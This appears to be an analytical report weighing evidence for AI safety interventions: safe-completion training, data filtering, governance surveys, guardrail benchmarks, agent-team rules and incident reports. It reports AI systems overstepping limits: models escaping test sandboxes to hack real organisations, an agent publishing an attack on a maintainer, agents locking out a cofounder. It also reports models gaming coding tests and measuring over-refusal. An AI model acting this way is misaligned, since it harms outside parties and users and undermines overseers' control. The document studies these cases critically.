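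A reply can score as helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safer route. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a detailed, dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward, the product of the two, is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe general answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours the general answer. However, this formula does not make safety an absolute limit. A more detailed answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a borderline safety score of 0.8 would get 0.72, which is higher than the reward for the fully safe answer.

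Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same non-safety training data. The only intended difference was that one learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. The production pair was o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained in safe completion. Those two also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

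Yuan and colleagues tested every model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, collecting four answers to each prompt. More than half of the prompts were about illicit activity. Another AI model classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (possibly legitimate, possibly harmful). It also labeled each answer safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

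In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, but Yuan and colleagues think the decline consisted mostly of milder failures. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

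Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit activity. Three to five people judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which or being shown OpenAI's safety policy. In the table, "safe" is the share of answers that reviewers rated safe or borderline safe, and "wins" is the share of comparisons in which they found that model's answer more helpful.

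| Pair | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe completion | Wins, refusal training | Wins, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Production (o3 and GPT-5 Thinking) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Excluding them, safe completion won about 64% of the time in both pairs. The production pair therefore adds little evidence for the method beyond showing that the advantage also appeared in a released product. The controlled pair is good evidence that safe completion is more helpful than refusal training on this kind of prompt, with no loss of safety. Reviewers also rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe.

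However, both models in the controlled pair had safety training, so the study does not measure how much safety training itself reduces helpfulness. If refusal training made a model 10 points less helpful and safe completion made it 4 points less helpful, the study would show the 6-point difference but not the 4-point loss. It supports the claim that one method reduces helpfulness less than the other, but doesn't show that either method leaves helpfulness intact. Since every prompt was safety-related, the study also doesn't measure any change in maths or coding performance.

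The automated helpfulness scores are especially easy to misread because each model's average covers only the answers that the grader judged safe. In an example with ten borderline prompts and, again, invented scores, the refusal-trained model refuses three prompts, for 1 point each, and answers three fully and safely, for 4 points each. It answers the other four fully but unsafely, so those answers are excluded and its average is 2.5. The safe-completion model does the same on the first six prompts but gives safe partial answers to the other four, for 3 points each, so its average is 2.7. Its average is higher even though none of its answers is more helpful and four are less helpful. The human comparisons avoid this problem because reviewers compared the two models' answers whether or not they were safe.

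OpenAI's pyrotechnics example works the same way. o3 had fully answered a neutrally worded question. GPT-5, given the same question, withheld the electrical figures, pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Under OpenAI's policy, this counts as an improvement, and it may well be one for the public, but a licensed fireworks technician would have received less help than from o3.

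The automated scale may also overstate how useful the gain is. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point. A flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so better-written refusals could account for much of the rise. On benign and dual-use prompts, which matter more to legitimate users, the gains were statistically significant but small.

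Finally, OpenAI developed the method, wrote the policy that defined a safe answer and chose the prompts from its own traffic. It had also revised its policy on illicit activity to allow general information that its models had previously refused to give. Some of the gain, at least between o3 and GPT-5, may come from the looser policy rather than the new reward. The reviewers' preference for safe completion is reassuring because they judged safety by their own standards. An outside team could resolve more of the uncertainty by repeating the controlled comparison with its own prompts and adding a third model that has no safety training.

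### Changing what the model reads

A developer can also intervene before a model has learned anything dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. This excluded about 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a final stage with higher-quality text. To give all models the same amount of training, the researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

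In this well-matched comparison, O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of capabilities unrelated to the material filtered out, based on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On the harder version of a test of knowledge related to biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also held up well against as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on the filtered-out material.

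Biologists are the most likely to notice a loss, and the claim of no degradation doesn't cover their work. Some of that loss may be recoverable, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a weakness if anyone can supply the information, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could use this ability by letting trusted users' sessions consult a database of the missing knowledge.

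In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced biology ability less than removing documents did.

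The largest filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects did not noticeably change. This fits Young's expectation that safety interventions cause a lasting loss in skills that overlap with the dangerous ones and little or no loss in the rest. The loss in medical ability grew with model size, and if that continues in models hundreds of times larger, the choice of what to filter will matter a great deal.

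Rathi and Radford also tested the worry that a model must know about a danger to refuse requests about it. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so over-refusal depended heavily on whether the filter removed tokens or whole documents.

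Adding text to the training data can have a cost too. *Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment whose control model came from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered training run. Researchers trained another model of the same size from scratch, and about 1% of its training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. In one set of test scenarios, before any training as an assistant, this model made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the control. Other versions received such documents only late in training. The paper calls the effect on capability a "minimal safety tax". These are the scores after all models had received identical training as assistants:

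| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU (knowledge) | ARC Easy (school science) | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Good examples added throughout | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Good examples added in the late stage | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Good examples added at the very end | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

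An average loss of 2 to 4 points may be worth accepting for that much better behaviour, but calling it "minimal" understates it. Adding the documents throughout training lowered two of the scores by 11 points each. Adding them late lowered MMLU by 6 points, although the paper describes MMLU as largely consistent.

These losses are also hard to attribute to the documents' message. The researchers lacked the resources to train each model several times, so some differences may be chance. They also point out that others had tuned the original data for several of these tests, so any added text might lower the scores. Adding the same amount of synthetic text about, say, gardening would show whether good examples of AI behaviour lower the scores more than other added text does.

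### Rewarding good behaviour

Some of the best evidence for an actual gain comes from a 2026 OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether training a model to be honest, careful and open to correction in realistic situations would improve its behaviour elsewhere. They replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement learning run with conversations that tested fifteen such traits. For example, a firmware engineer under time pressure might ask for a risky update to hundreds of warehouse robots. The control model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on standard data.

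The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health advice, with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points. It got significantly worse on three. Since the training displaced ordinary data, a small loss of capability would have been unsurprising, but all four capability scores went up:

| Test | Control | Beneficial training | Difference in points (95% interval) |
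|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The gains in science and software are statistically significant. The other two results are compatible with a gain or a loss. Whether a possible 3.5-point loss in instruction following is negligible depends on a margin that researchers should choose before the test. The intervals also seem to reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, so if Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model of each kind, some of the difference could come from chance variation in training.

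They cautiously present these results as a lack of evidence for degradation, which seems right. To claim more, they would need to explain why training in honesty and caution improves software engineering. One possible explanation is that the new model cheats less. In a related run that used only health conversations, the score for avoiding cheats on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model that stops trying to get around tests may put more effort into fixing the program. Reading both models' failed SWE-Bench attempts would be an easy way to check.

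Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. This model showed no significant improvement on ten tests of alignment, health and mental health, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. The reward therefore seems to explain the better behaviour. Running the four capability tests on the model rewarded for helpfulness would show whether the reward also explains the gain in coding, or whether the new conversations were good training material.

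Refusals also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, which could have made the model look better without improving its judgement. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this by comparing only the cases in which neither model refused, and the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. None of the four capability tests would measure this increase, which affects people whose ordinary requests the control model would have answered.

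## The case that governance helps organisations get more from AI

Some safety interventions change how an organisation uses a model rather than the model itself. A bank might log everything its AI agents do, limit which customer records they can read, and name a person who must approve each new system. Companies that sell software or advice for this work call it AI governance. They argue that it speeds up new projects, even though every check takes time.

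Proponents argue that a manager who can't tell what an agent will do with customer data has good reason to keep the project as a pilot, but can approve wider use if the agent has clear limits, its actions are recorded and someone can stop it. Journal of Accountancy, covering a survey by the advisory firm Grant Thornton, quotes the view that leaders with governance move faster "because they have the confidence to scale". IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026) argues that companies have to build limits into the system because an agent can make thousands of decisions a day, more than any committee can review. The accounting and consulting firm EY expects governance to reassure anxious employees and prevent expensive failures. Vendors often cite particular incidents as a warning.

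All of this is plausible, and the part about confidence would be cheap to test. Researchers could show half of a group of managers a project proposal that includes monitoring, show the rest the same proposal without it, and compare approval rates. Most of the published evidence instead compares organisations that already have governance with organisations that don't.

### Twelve times more projects

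One of the largest claims comes from Databricks' *State of AI Agents*, published in January 2026. Databricks sells a platform on which companies store data and build AI systems, and the report draws on usage data from more than 20,000 of its customers, including over 60% of the Fortune 500. Companies that used AI governance put over 12 times more AI projects into production, meaning real use. Companies that used evaluation tools, which test the quality of an AI system's output, put nearly six times more into production.

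Usage data has an advantage over surveys because it records what customers did and doesn't depend on what they remember or would like to believe. According to the short methodology page, the data is aggregated and anonymous, covers November 2024 to October 2025 where possible, and comes from customers ranging from startups to very large enterprises. The page doesn't define a project or specify how much use of governance counts as adoption. It also gives no number of adopters, comparison group or adjustment for company size.

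Databricks also sells a governance tool, AI Gateway. Its report gives the same sevenfold growth in nine months for AI Gateway as for AI governance, so the two categories are probably much the same. The report describes governance as "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale, and governance and evaluation tools as "key drivers" of getting AI into production. These are causal claims, which a ratio between two self-selected groups can't support.

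Company size could produce the whole ratio. A multinational bank has a compliance department that insists on governance, and it also has hundreds of teams with ideas for AI projects. Grant Thornton found that larger organisations were more likely to be very confident of passing an audit of their AI governance, and more likely to have a tested plan for AI failures. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 companies use a platform and that governance has no effect on any of them:

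| | Companies | Projects per company | With governance | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 84 | 80 | 20 |
| Small | 900 | 4 | 18 | 882 |

Each large company runs 84 projects and each small one runs 4, whether or not it has governance. The 98 adopters are 80 large companies and 18 small ones, so they have 80 × 84 + 18 × 4 = 6,792 projects, an average of 69.3. The other 902 companies are 20 large and 882 small ones, so they have 20 × 84 + 882 × 4 = 5,208 projects, an average of 5.8. Adopters therefore run 12 times as many projects on average, but there is no difference between companies of the same size.

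The ratio also depends on the comparison group. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026), the 12-fold figure compares governance users with "the average firm". In the example above, the average company has 12 projects, so comparing adopters with that average would give a ratio of only 5.8. If Databricks did compare governance users with the average of all its customers, the ratio between users and non-users is larger than 12. In either case, the size of the ratio doesn't show what caused the difference.

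Cause and effect may also run the other way, with companies buying governance because they already have many live projects. Craig Wiley, who directs AI products at Databricks, told SiliconANGLE that governance tends to follow adoption, and that companies start to worry about it once they have built enough "that it starts to get nerve-wracking". He also called control and governance the difference between success and failure for many organisations. Both could be true if a company buys governance after its first 50 projects and then finds the next 50 easier to approve. But we can't tell from the ratio how much of the gap existed before the purchase.

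A third possibility is that companies adopt the product as part of going into production. Databricks describes governance as a layer that sets guardrails and rate limits, and a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a system accepts) is of little use until real users are sending requests. If teams normally switch the tool on at launch, counting its users is close to counting companies that have launched something. Those users would then have more AI in production than non-users even if the tool did nothing to help them get there.

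Databricks could narrow this down with data it already has, by publishing the ratio separately for companies of similar size and tracking each customer's projects before and after adoption. If the ratio fell from 12 to 2 among similar companies, there might still be a real effect, but it would be much smaller than the headline figure. The number of projects is also weak evidence of their value, since a company can put many useless chatbots into production.

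### What executives report

Surveys can ask about value directly, but some don't. PwC (2025) reports that 58% of executives "say that Responsible AI initiatives improve return on investment and organizational efficiency". The respondents were 310 US business leaders at director level or above, who were asked to pick "the biggest benefits organizations can gain" from such practices and could choose as many as they liked. The question asked for an opinion about organisations in general, so respondents could honestly choose that benefit even if their own company had gained nothing.

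Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 senior business leaders in the US in early 2026 and announced that "well-governed AI is showing results". Its main figure compares organisations by how far they have adopted AI, not by how well they govern it. Of those with fully integrated AI, 58% reported revenue growth from AI, against 15% of those still running pilots. A company that is only trialling AI has had little chance to earn money from it, however good or bad its governance. Fully integrated organisations were also much more confident of passing a governance audit, but having used AI for longer could explain both the confidence and the revenue. Grant Thornton warns in the small print that the correlations should not be treated as evidence of causation.

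EY (2025) comes closer to the right comparison. It surveyed 975 senior executives at organisations with more than US$1 billion in annual revenue. Those whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. The press release calls this a correlation. EY's longer article, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, goes further, calling responsible AI a "performance lever" and saying "the latest data proves it".

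The revenue threshold removes small companies from the sample, but other confounders remain. Technology, media and telecoms companies were ahead on governance (74% had an oversight committee, against 61% elsewhere), and they may also find it easier to make money from AI. The same person reported both the governance and the results, and an executive who is pleased with the company's AI programme may rate both generously. Respondents also may not have understood their own controls well, since only 12% got all five right when EY asked them to match five AI risks with the appropriate controls.

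Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees. Organisations that regularly assessed their AI systems were over three times more likely to achieve high value from generative AI, and those that bought outside governance products were 1.9 times more likely. Those that expanded AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely, the highest figure Gartner gives. Gartner lists this expansion as a governance practice, but it means relaxing a restriction, and companies are most likely to do that when the AI is already working well. Gartner's analyst Kjell Carlsson says that some practices only reduce risk while others also add value. This is more careful than claiming that governance in general adds value, but these figures can't establish either claim.

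The largest ratio in this group comes from a survey of 2,000 technology executives by IBM (2026), which sells AI systems and consulting. Organisations that built control into their AI systems deployed 16 times more agents than those relying on manual governance, and had 25% fewer incidents. If both figures compare the same two sets of organisations, those with built-in control had about 95% fewer incidents per agent (0.75 ÷ 16 is roughly 0.05). Governance could have an effect that large, but the two sets of organisations may also have counted agents or incidents differently.

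According to IBM's full report, organisations with all three recommended capabilities, including built-in governance, deploy only 2.6 times more agents. Adding two good practices to governance should not shrink its advantage so much. The two ratios presumably use different comparison groups, and a buyer needs to know what those groups are before relying on either ratio.

### A guardrail benchmark with a sponsor's name on it

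Benchmark results don't depend on who chose to adopt which product, because the tester decides which prompts each product gets. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guardrail models, the classifiers used as runtime filters. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published it "in partnership with NVIDIA". The company says it did the analysis independently, but doesn't say whether Nvidia paid for the work or helped choose the tests. Nvidia had a stake in the result, since several of its Nemotron safety models were compared with models from companies such as Google, Meta and IBM.

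Every model labelled the same 7,232 prompts as safe or unsafe. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot. Another 1,699 came from WildGuardTest, and 450 came from XSTest, the test of exaggerated refusals that Xie and colleagues also used. The models judged only the user's prompt, so the results don't measure how well the models catch a harmful reply to an innocent question.

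A false positive here is a safe prompt that the guardrail flags. Artificial Analysis reports specificity, the share of safe prompts that a model lets through, so a specificity of 95% means a false positive rate of 5%. The headline score combines false positives with misses in a measure called F1:

**F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)**

The F1 formula leaves out safe prompts that the model correctly lets through, so the score depends heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. A hypothetical guardrail that catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would score about 0.92 on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. The same guardrail would score about 0.70 on ToxicChat, where only about 7% of prompts are toxic, because there are many more safe prompts to wrongly flag for each toxic one. Artificial Analysis averages the three scores with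 equal weight, which gives the 450 prompts of XSTest as much influence as the 5,083 of ToxicChat. A buyer who cares about harmless customers would learn more from specificity, the share of safe prompts correctly let through, preferably measured on prompts from those customers.

The set-up may also have favoured some models. Nvidia's models and several rivals ran with their makers' own templates, but Artificial Analysis wrote the safety policy itself for models that need a written one, including those from IBM and Google. The policy it gave Google's ShieldGemma covered more than the four categories that Google advertises. Artificial Analysis published all these prompts, so a rival company can rerun the test with its own wording.

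Language is another gap. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests on questions from refugees and asylum seekers. In these tests, text-only guardrails often approved answers they could not check, and they scored matching English and Farsi policies differently.

This benchmark doesn't include a product without a guardrail, so even a perfect version would only help a company choose between guardrails. Artificial Analysis doesn't claim that guardrails improve a product. It calls them "a tax on every request", because each adds delay and expense.

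### Letting chance or events decide who gets governance

A company that plans to give a governance tool to all forty of its divisions could draw lots for the order. Divisions that get the tool late then serve as the control condition for those that get it early. Suppose that over six months the early divisions go from an average of 5 live projects to 9, while the waiting divisions go from 5 to 8. Subtracting one change from the other gives the effect:

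**(9 − 5) − (8 − 5) = 1 project per division**

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all four extra projects to the tool, although three would have happened anyway. The main danger is that waiting divisions postpone their launches until the tool arrives, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The company should also count projects that failed or that it withdrew, since governance might help by stopping bad ones. A vendor could run a similar trial by offering randomly selected customers free access six months early.

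Sometimes an outside event determines who can use an AI tool. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Italian programmers did not choose to lose access, so comparing them with programmers in nearby countries avoids the problem that keen adopters may differ from other programmers. Two economists analysed the ban twice and reached quite different conclusions.

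Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. That figure comes from one measure, whether a user published a release (a packaged version of a program) on a given day. Among users who listed an organisation, the chance of publishing one fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. Three broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and no measure changed significantly for users who listed no organisation. Over the next three business days, no measure changed significantly for either group.

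*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this analysis with a larger one. It followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and looked at four working days after the ban. The ban had no significant overall effect on the main measure, which was whether a user did any productive work on the site that day. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, which rules out anything like a halving.

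Users with newer accounts became about 8% more likely to produce something, though the evidence for this was weak. There was stronger evidence that project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users may have resolved slightly fewer reported problems. One explanation is that ChatGPT in early 2023 gave beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise, but the economists acknowledge that the tool may just have been a distraction.

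The researchers also repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier, and again as if it had started in the week before Easter 2022. Neither test showed a similar pattern, which makes an ordinary seasonal difference between countries less likely. However, other AI tools remained available during the ban, some Italians got round it, and four days is a short time. A result about ChatGPT in 2023 also doesn't show what a company would lose by blocking today's coding agents. The two versions offer a more lasting lesson for anyone who wants to test governance. Although the ban determined who lost access, the headline finding still depended on how the researchers chose to measure output.

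### Governance rules for teams of AI agents

When the staff are AI agents, researchers can run the same small organisation hundreds of times with different rules. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In the basic team, a manager agent divided a programming task among eight coding agents. The researchers compared this team with a single agent doing the whole task, then added various rules. They assigned the set-ups at random and ran most of them about 30 times per model.

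In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the safety goal required treating at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

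Teams put much less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the basic team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for the two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

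The table shows how much each change raised the safety score above the basic team's, across all five models. For the recommender, the safety score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change to the basic team | Sepsis (points) | Recommender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification from the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
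| One coder named as safety lead, with power to edit any file | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Specification and safety lead together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Some sensible-sounding rules did little. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. Combining a specification with a safety lead was the most dependable approach, but on the recommender it still left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points below the single agent. A company can't assume that any form of governance will work, and a rule that works for one task may do almost nothing for another.

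Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. They used another AI model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the percentages are weaker evidence of cause than the gains in the table.

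The study doesn't show that governance makes a team better at its job. The safety and business goals conflict by design, so a higher safety score generally meant a lower business score. Even a perfect sepsis program could treat only 14 patients within the budget, catching half the cases. Treating 27 instead would lower its business score from 0.86 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that treated everyone would get a perfect safety score and a business score of zero, however poorly it detected sepsis.

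Testing the vendors' claim would require a task on which a good team can meet both goals. Researchers could raise the budget to $2,000 per patient, which is enough to treat all 28 sepsis cases and another 14 people by mistake. They could then compare how often teams with and without a safety lead catch 95% of cases within that budget. If the teams with a lead succeeded more often, governance would have improved the work as well as making it safer.

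## The case for acting on incidents

Companies often have to decide how to limit an AI system before anyone has time to run a proper experiment, and sometimes their only evidence is a report of something that went wrong. People who want to act on such reports accept that one event can't show how a safety intervention affects the average user, but they argue that many safety decisions don't depend on averages.

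Their simplest argument is that one case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. In February 2026 a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an AI agent. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent responded by publishing an article that attacked the volunteer's character. Maintainers of other projects now know that this is possible. They know less about why it happened. The volunteer described the agent as autonomous while its owner was still unknown, and whether that was accurate depends on what the owner had told it to do. (The operator did later come forward.)

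A second argument is that a detailed log can show how an incident happened. AI agents usually leave a record of each action, often with the reasoning that preceded it. If a log shows that an agent deleted a database using a password from a shared folder, the company can move the password immediately, without knowing how often agents do this.

Another reason to act on incidents is that some controlled trials would be unethical, such as one that let AI agents lock half of a group of hospitals out of their patient records. Even a harmless simulation would need an enormous number of runs to study very rare harms.

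Aviation and medicine both learn from individual cases. After a plane crash, investigators study the flight recorders, and a fault in one aircraft can lead to changes in every aircraft of that type. In 1961 the obstetrician William McBride wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* about thalidomide, which doctors were prescribing to pregnant women. He had seen severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers took the drug, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5% for abnormalities of any kind, and asked whether other readers had seen the same. This rough comparison was enough because the harm was so large and so unusual. That is rarely true when a user complains that a chatbot has got worse.

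How much evidence a company needs also depends on the price of the fix. Suppose another incident would cost $10 million and a fix costs $1,000. The fix is worth making if it lowers the chance of another incident by more than 1 in 10,000, so a company that has just had an incident hardly needs a precise estimate. A filter that costs $1 million a year in blocked legitimate work would have to prevent such an incident at least once every ten years, and the company can't tell from one incident report whether it would.

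### Anecdotes collected as data

*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), is the most careful attempt to treat anecdotes as data. It collects 26 stories of AI systems surprising the people who built them. Researchers supplied 16 of the stories firsthand. The others came from interviews and publications, and in some cases Dharna and colleagues asked the people involved for details. The paper lists the source of every story.

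In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves in the second game, now famous as "Move 37", was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. A single move like this is good evidence against the view that a trained system can only repeat what people already know.

Dharna and colleagues mostly excluded staged tests, such as scenarios built to find out whether a model will blackmail someone. They wanted behaviour that turned up while researchers were working on something else, which deals with the objection that the researchers provoked it. But every case was still included because it was surprising, and the collection has no matching record of the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Dharna and colleagues say their work demonstrates that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI".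 It may well be, but 26 cases selected this way can't show how common it is. They are better evidence that the problem isn't limited to one technique, since an earlier collection, from 2020, covered programs that evolve by imitating natural selection, and the new one adds game-playing systems, robots and language models.

Dharna and colleagues have opened a public repository for further stories. It would be much more useful if they asked each contributor roughly how many runs the team had done before the surprising one.

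### Models that left their test environments

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Anthropic started to review its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic announced three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a practice target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and it entered real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it.

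Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that two of the models had explained away good evidence that the systems were real, and that the models had a reckless tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. This is a problem for the argument from mechanism, because Anthropic's first reading was too generous even though it had complete logs, including the models' reasoning.

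The operational explanation still holds. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and more careful models presumably would have too. An event can have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it, so the event alone doesn't show which one to fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. Better isolation in Anthropic's own tests would not have prevented those actions.

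Others drew broader lessons. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that security experts called for tighter controls in organisations generally. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) calls on governments to outlaw large swarms of agents, arguing that people can't keep track of more than about ten. Such a ban might have prevented OpenAI's incident, in which many agents coordinated, but it would not have prevented any of Anthropic's four, because each run involved a single agent.

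### Incidents in sales material

Companies that sell safeguards also cite incidents. Bhavsar's *Production Guardrails for AI*, a guide from the AI testing company Galileo, opens with a series of failures. A Chevrolet dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. A chatbot at the delivery company DPD swore at a customer. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database. According to Bhavsar, each company could only put up with the damage or switch the system off, and guardrails would have given it a third option.

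The stories show that an unguarded chatbot can embarrass a company, but they are less convincing as evidence that a particular product would have helped. Bhavsar writes that nothing stood between the dealership's chatbot and the customer's screen, but also that the dealership "probably" had dashboards, which suggests Bhavsar was partly guessing about what was in place. Galileo could test its own filter simply by running the customer's message through it and publishing the result. The Replit story doesn't support the product, since Bhavsar says that preventing destructive actions requires a different kind of control from filtering text.

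An account of a failure also leaves out how the safeguard would affect ordinary use. Bhavsar warns about this in the same guide. If each of five filters passes 90% of legitimate messages, and their mistakes are independent, only 59% of those messages get through all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Bhavsar also cites a test in which one large platform's filters blocked 14% of harmless prompts. Losing 14% of its genuine enquiries might hurt a dealership more than the $1 car incident did, since the dealership easily avoided selling the car.

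### The agents that locked out a cofounder

Incidents can also support the opposite conclusion. In November 2026 Simeon Campos reported that a group of AI agents had locked his cofounder out of their company's AI system. The lockout lasted more than 24 hours, according to *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026). Two days after it happened, Campos, writing as simeon_c (2026) in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, called it "a direct consequence of the safety guardrails".

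Developers work hard to make models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help. Campos thinks no human could hold out against such persistent and skilful pressure without becoming paranoid about the subject, and that models become paranoid too. He argues that the paranoia spreads to anything that resembles the forbidden activity, so an agent doing legitimate work near cybersecurity may act against its own user. He adds that skilled attackers already get past the safeguards, so removing most of the cybersecurity ones would mainly help defenders, although he accepts that it would also help unskilled attackers.

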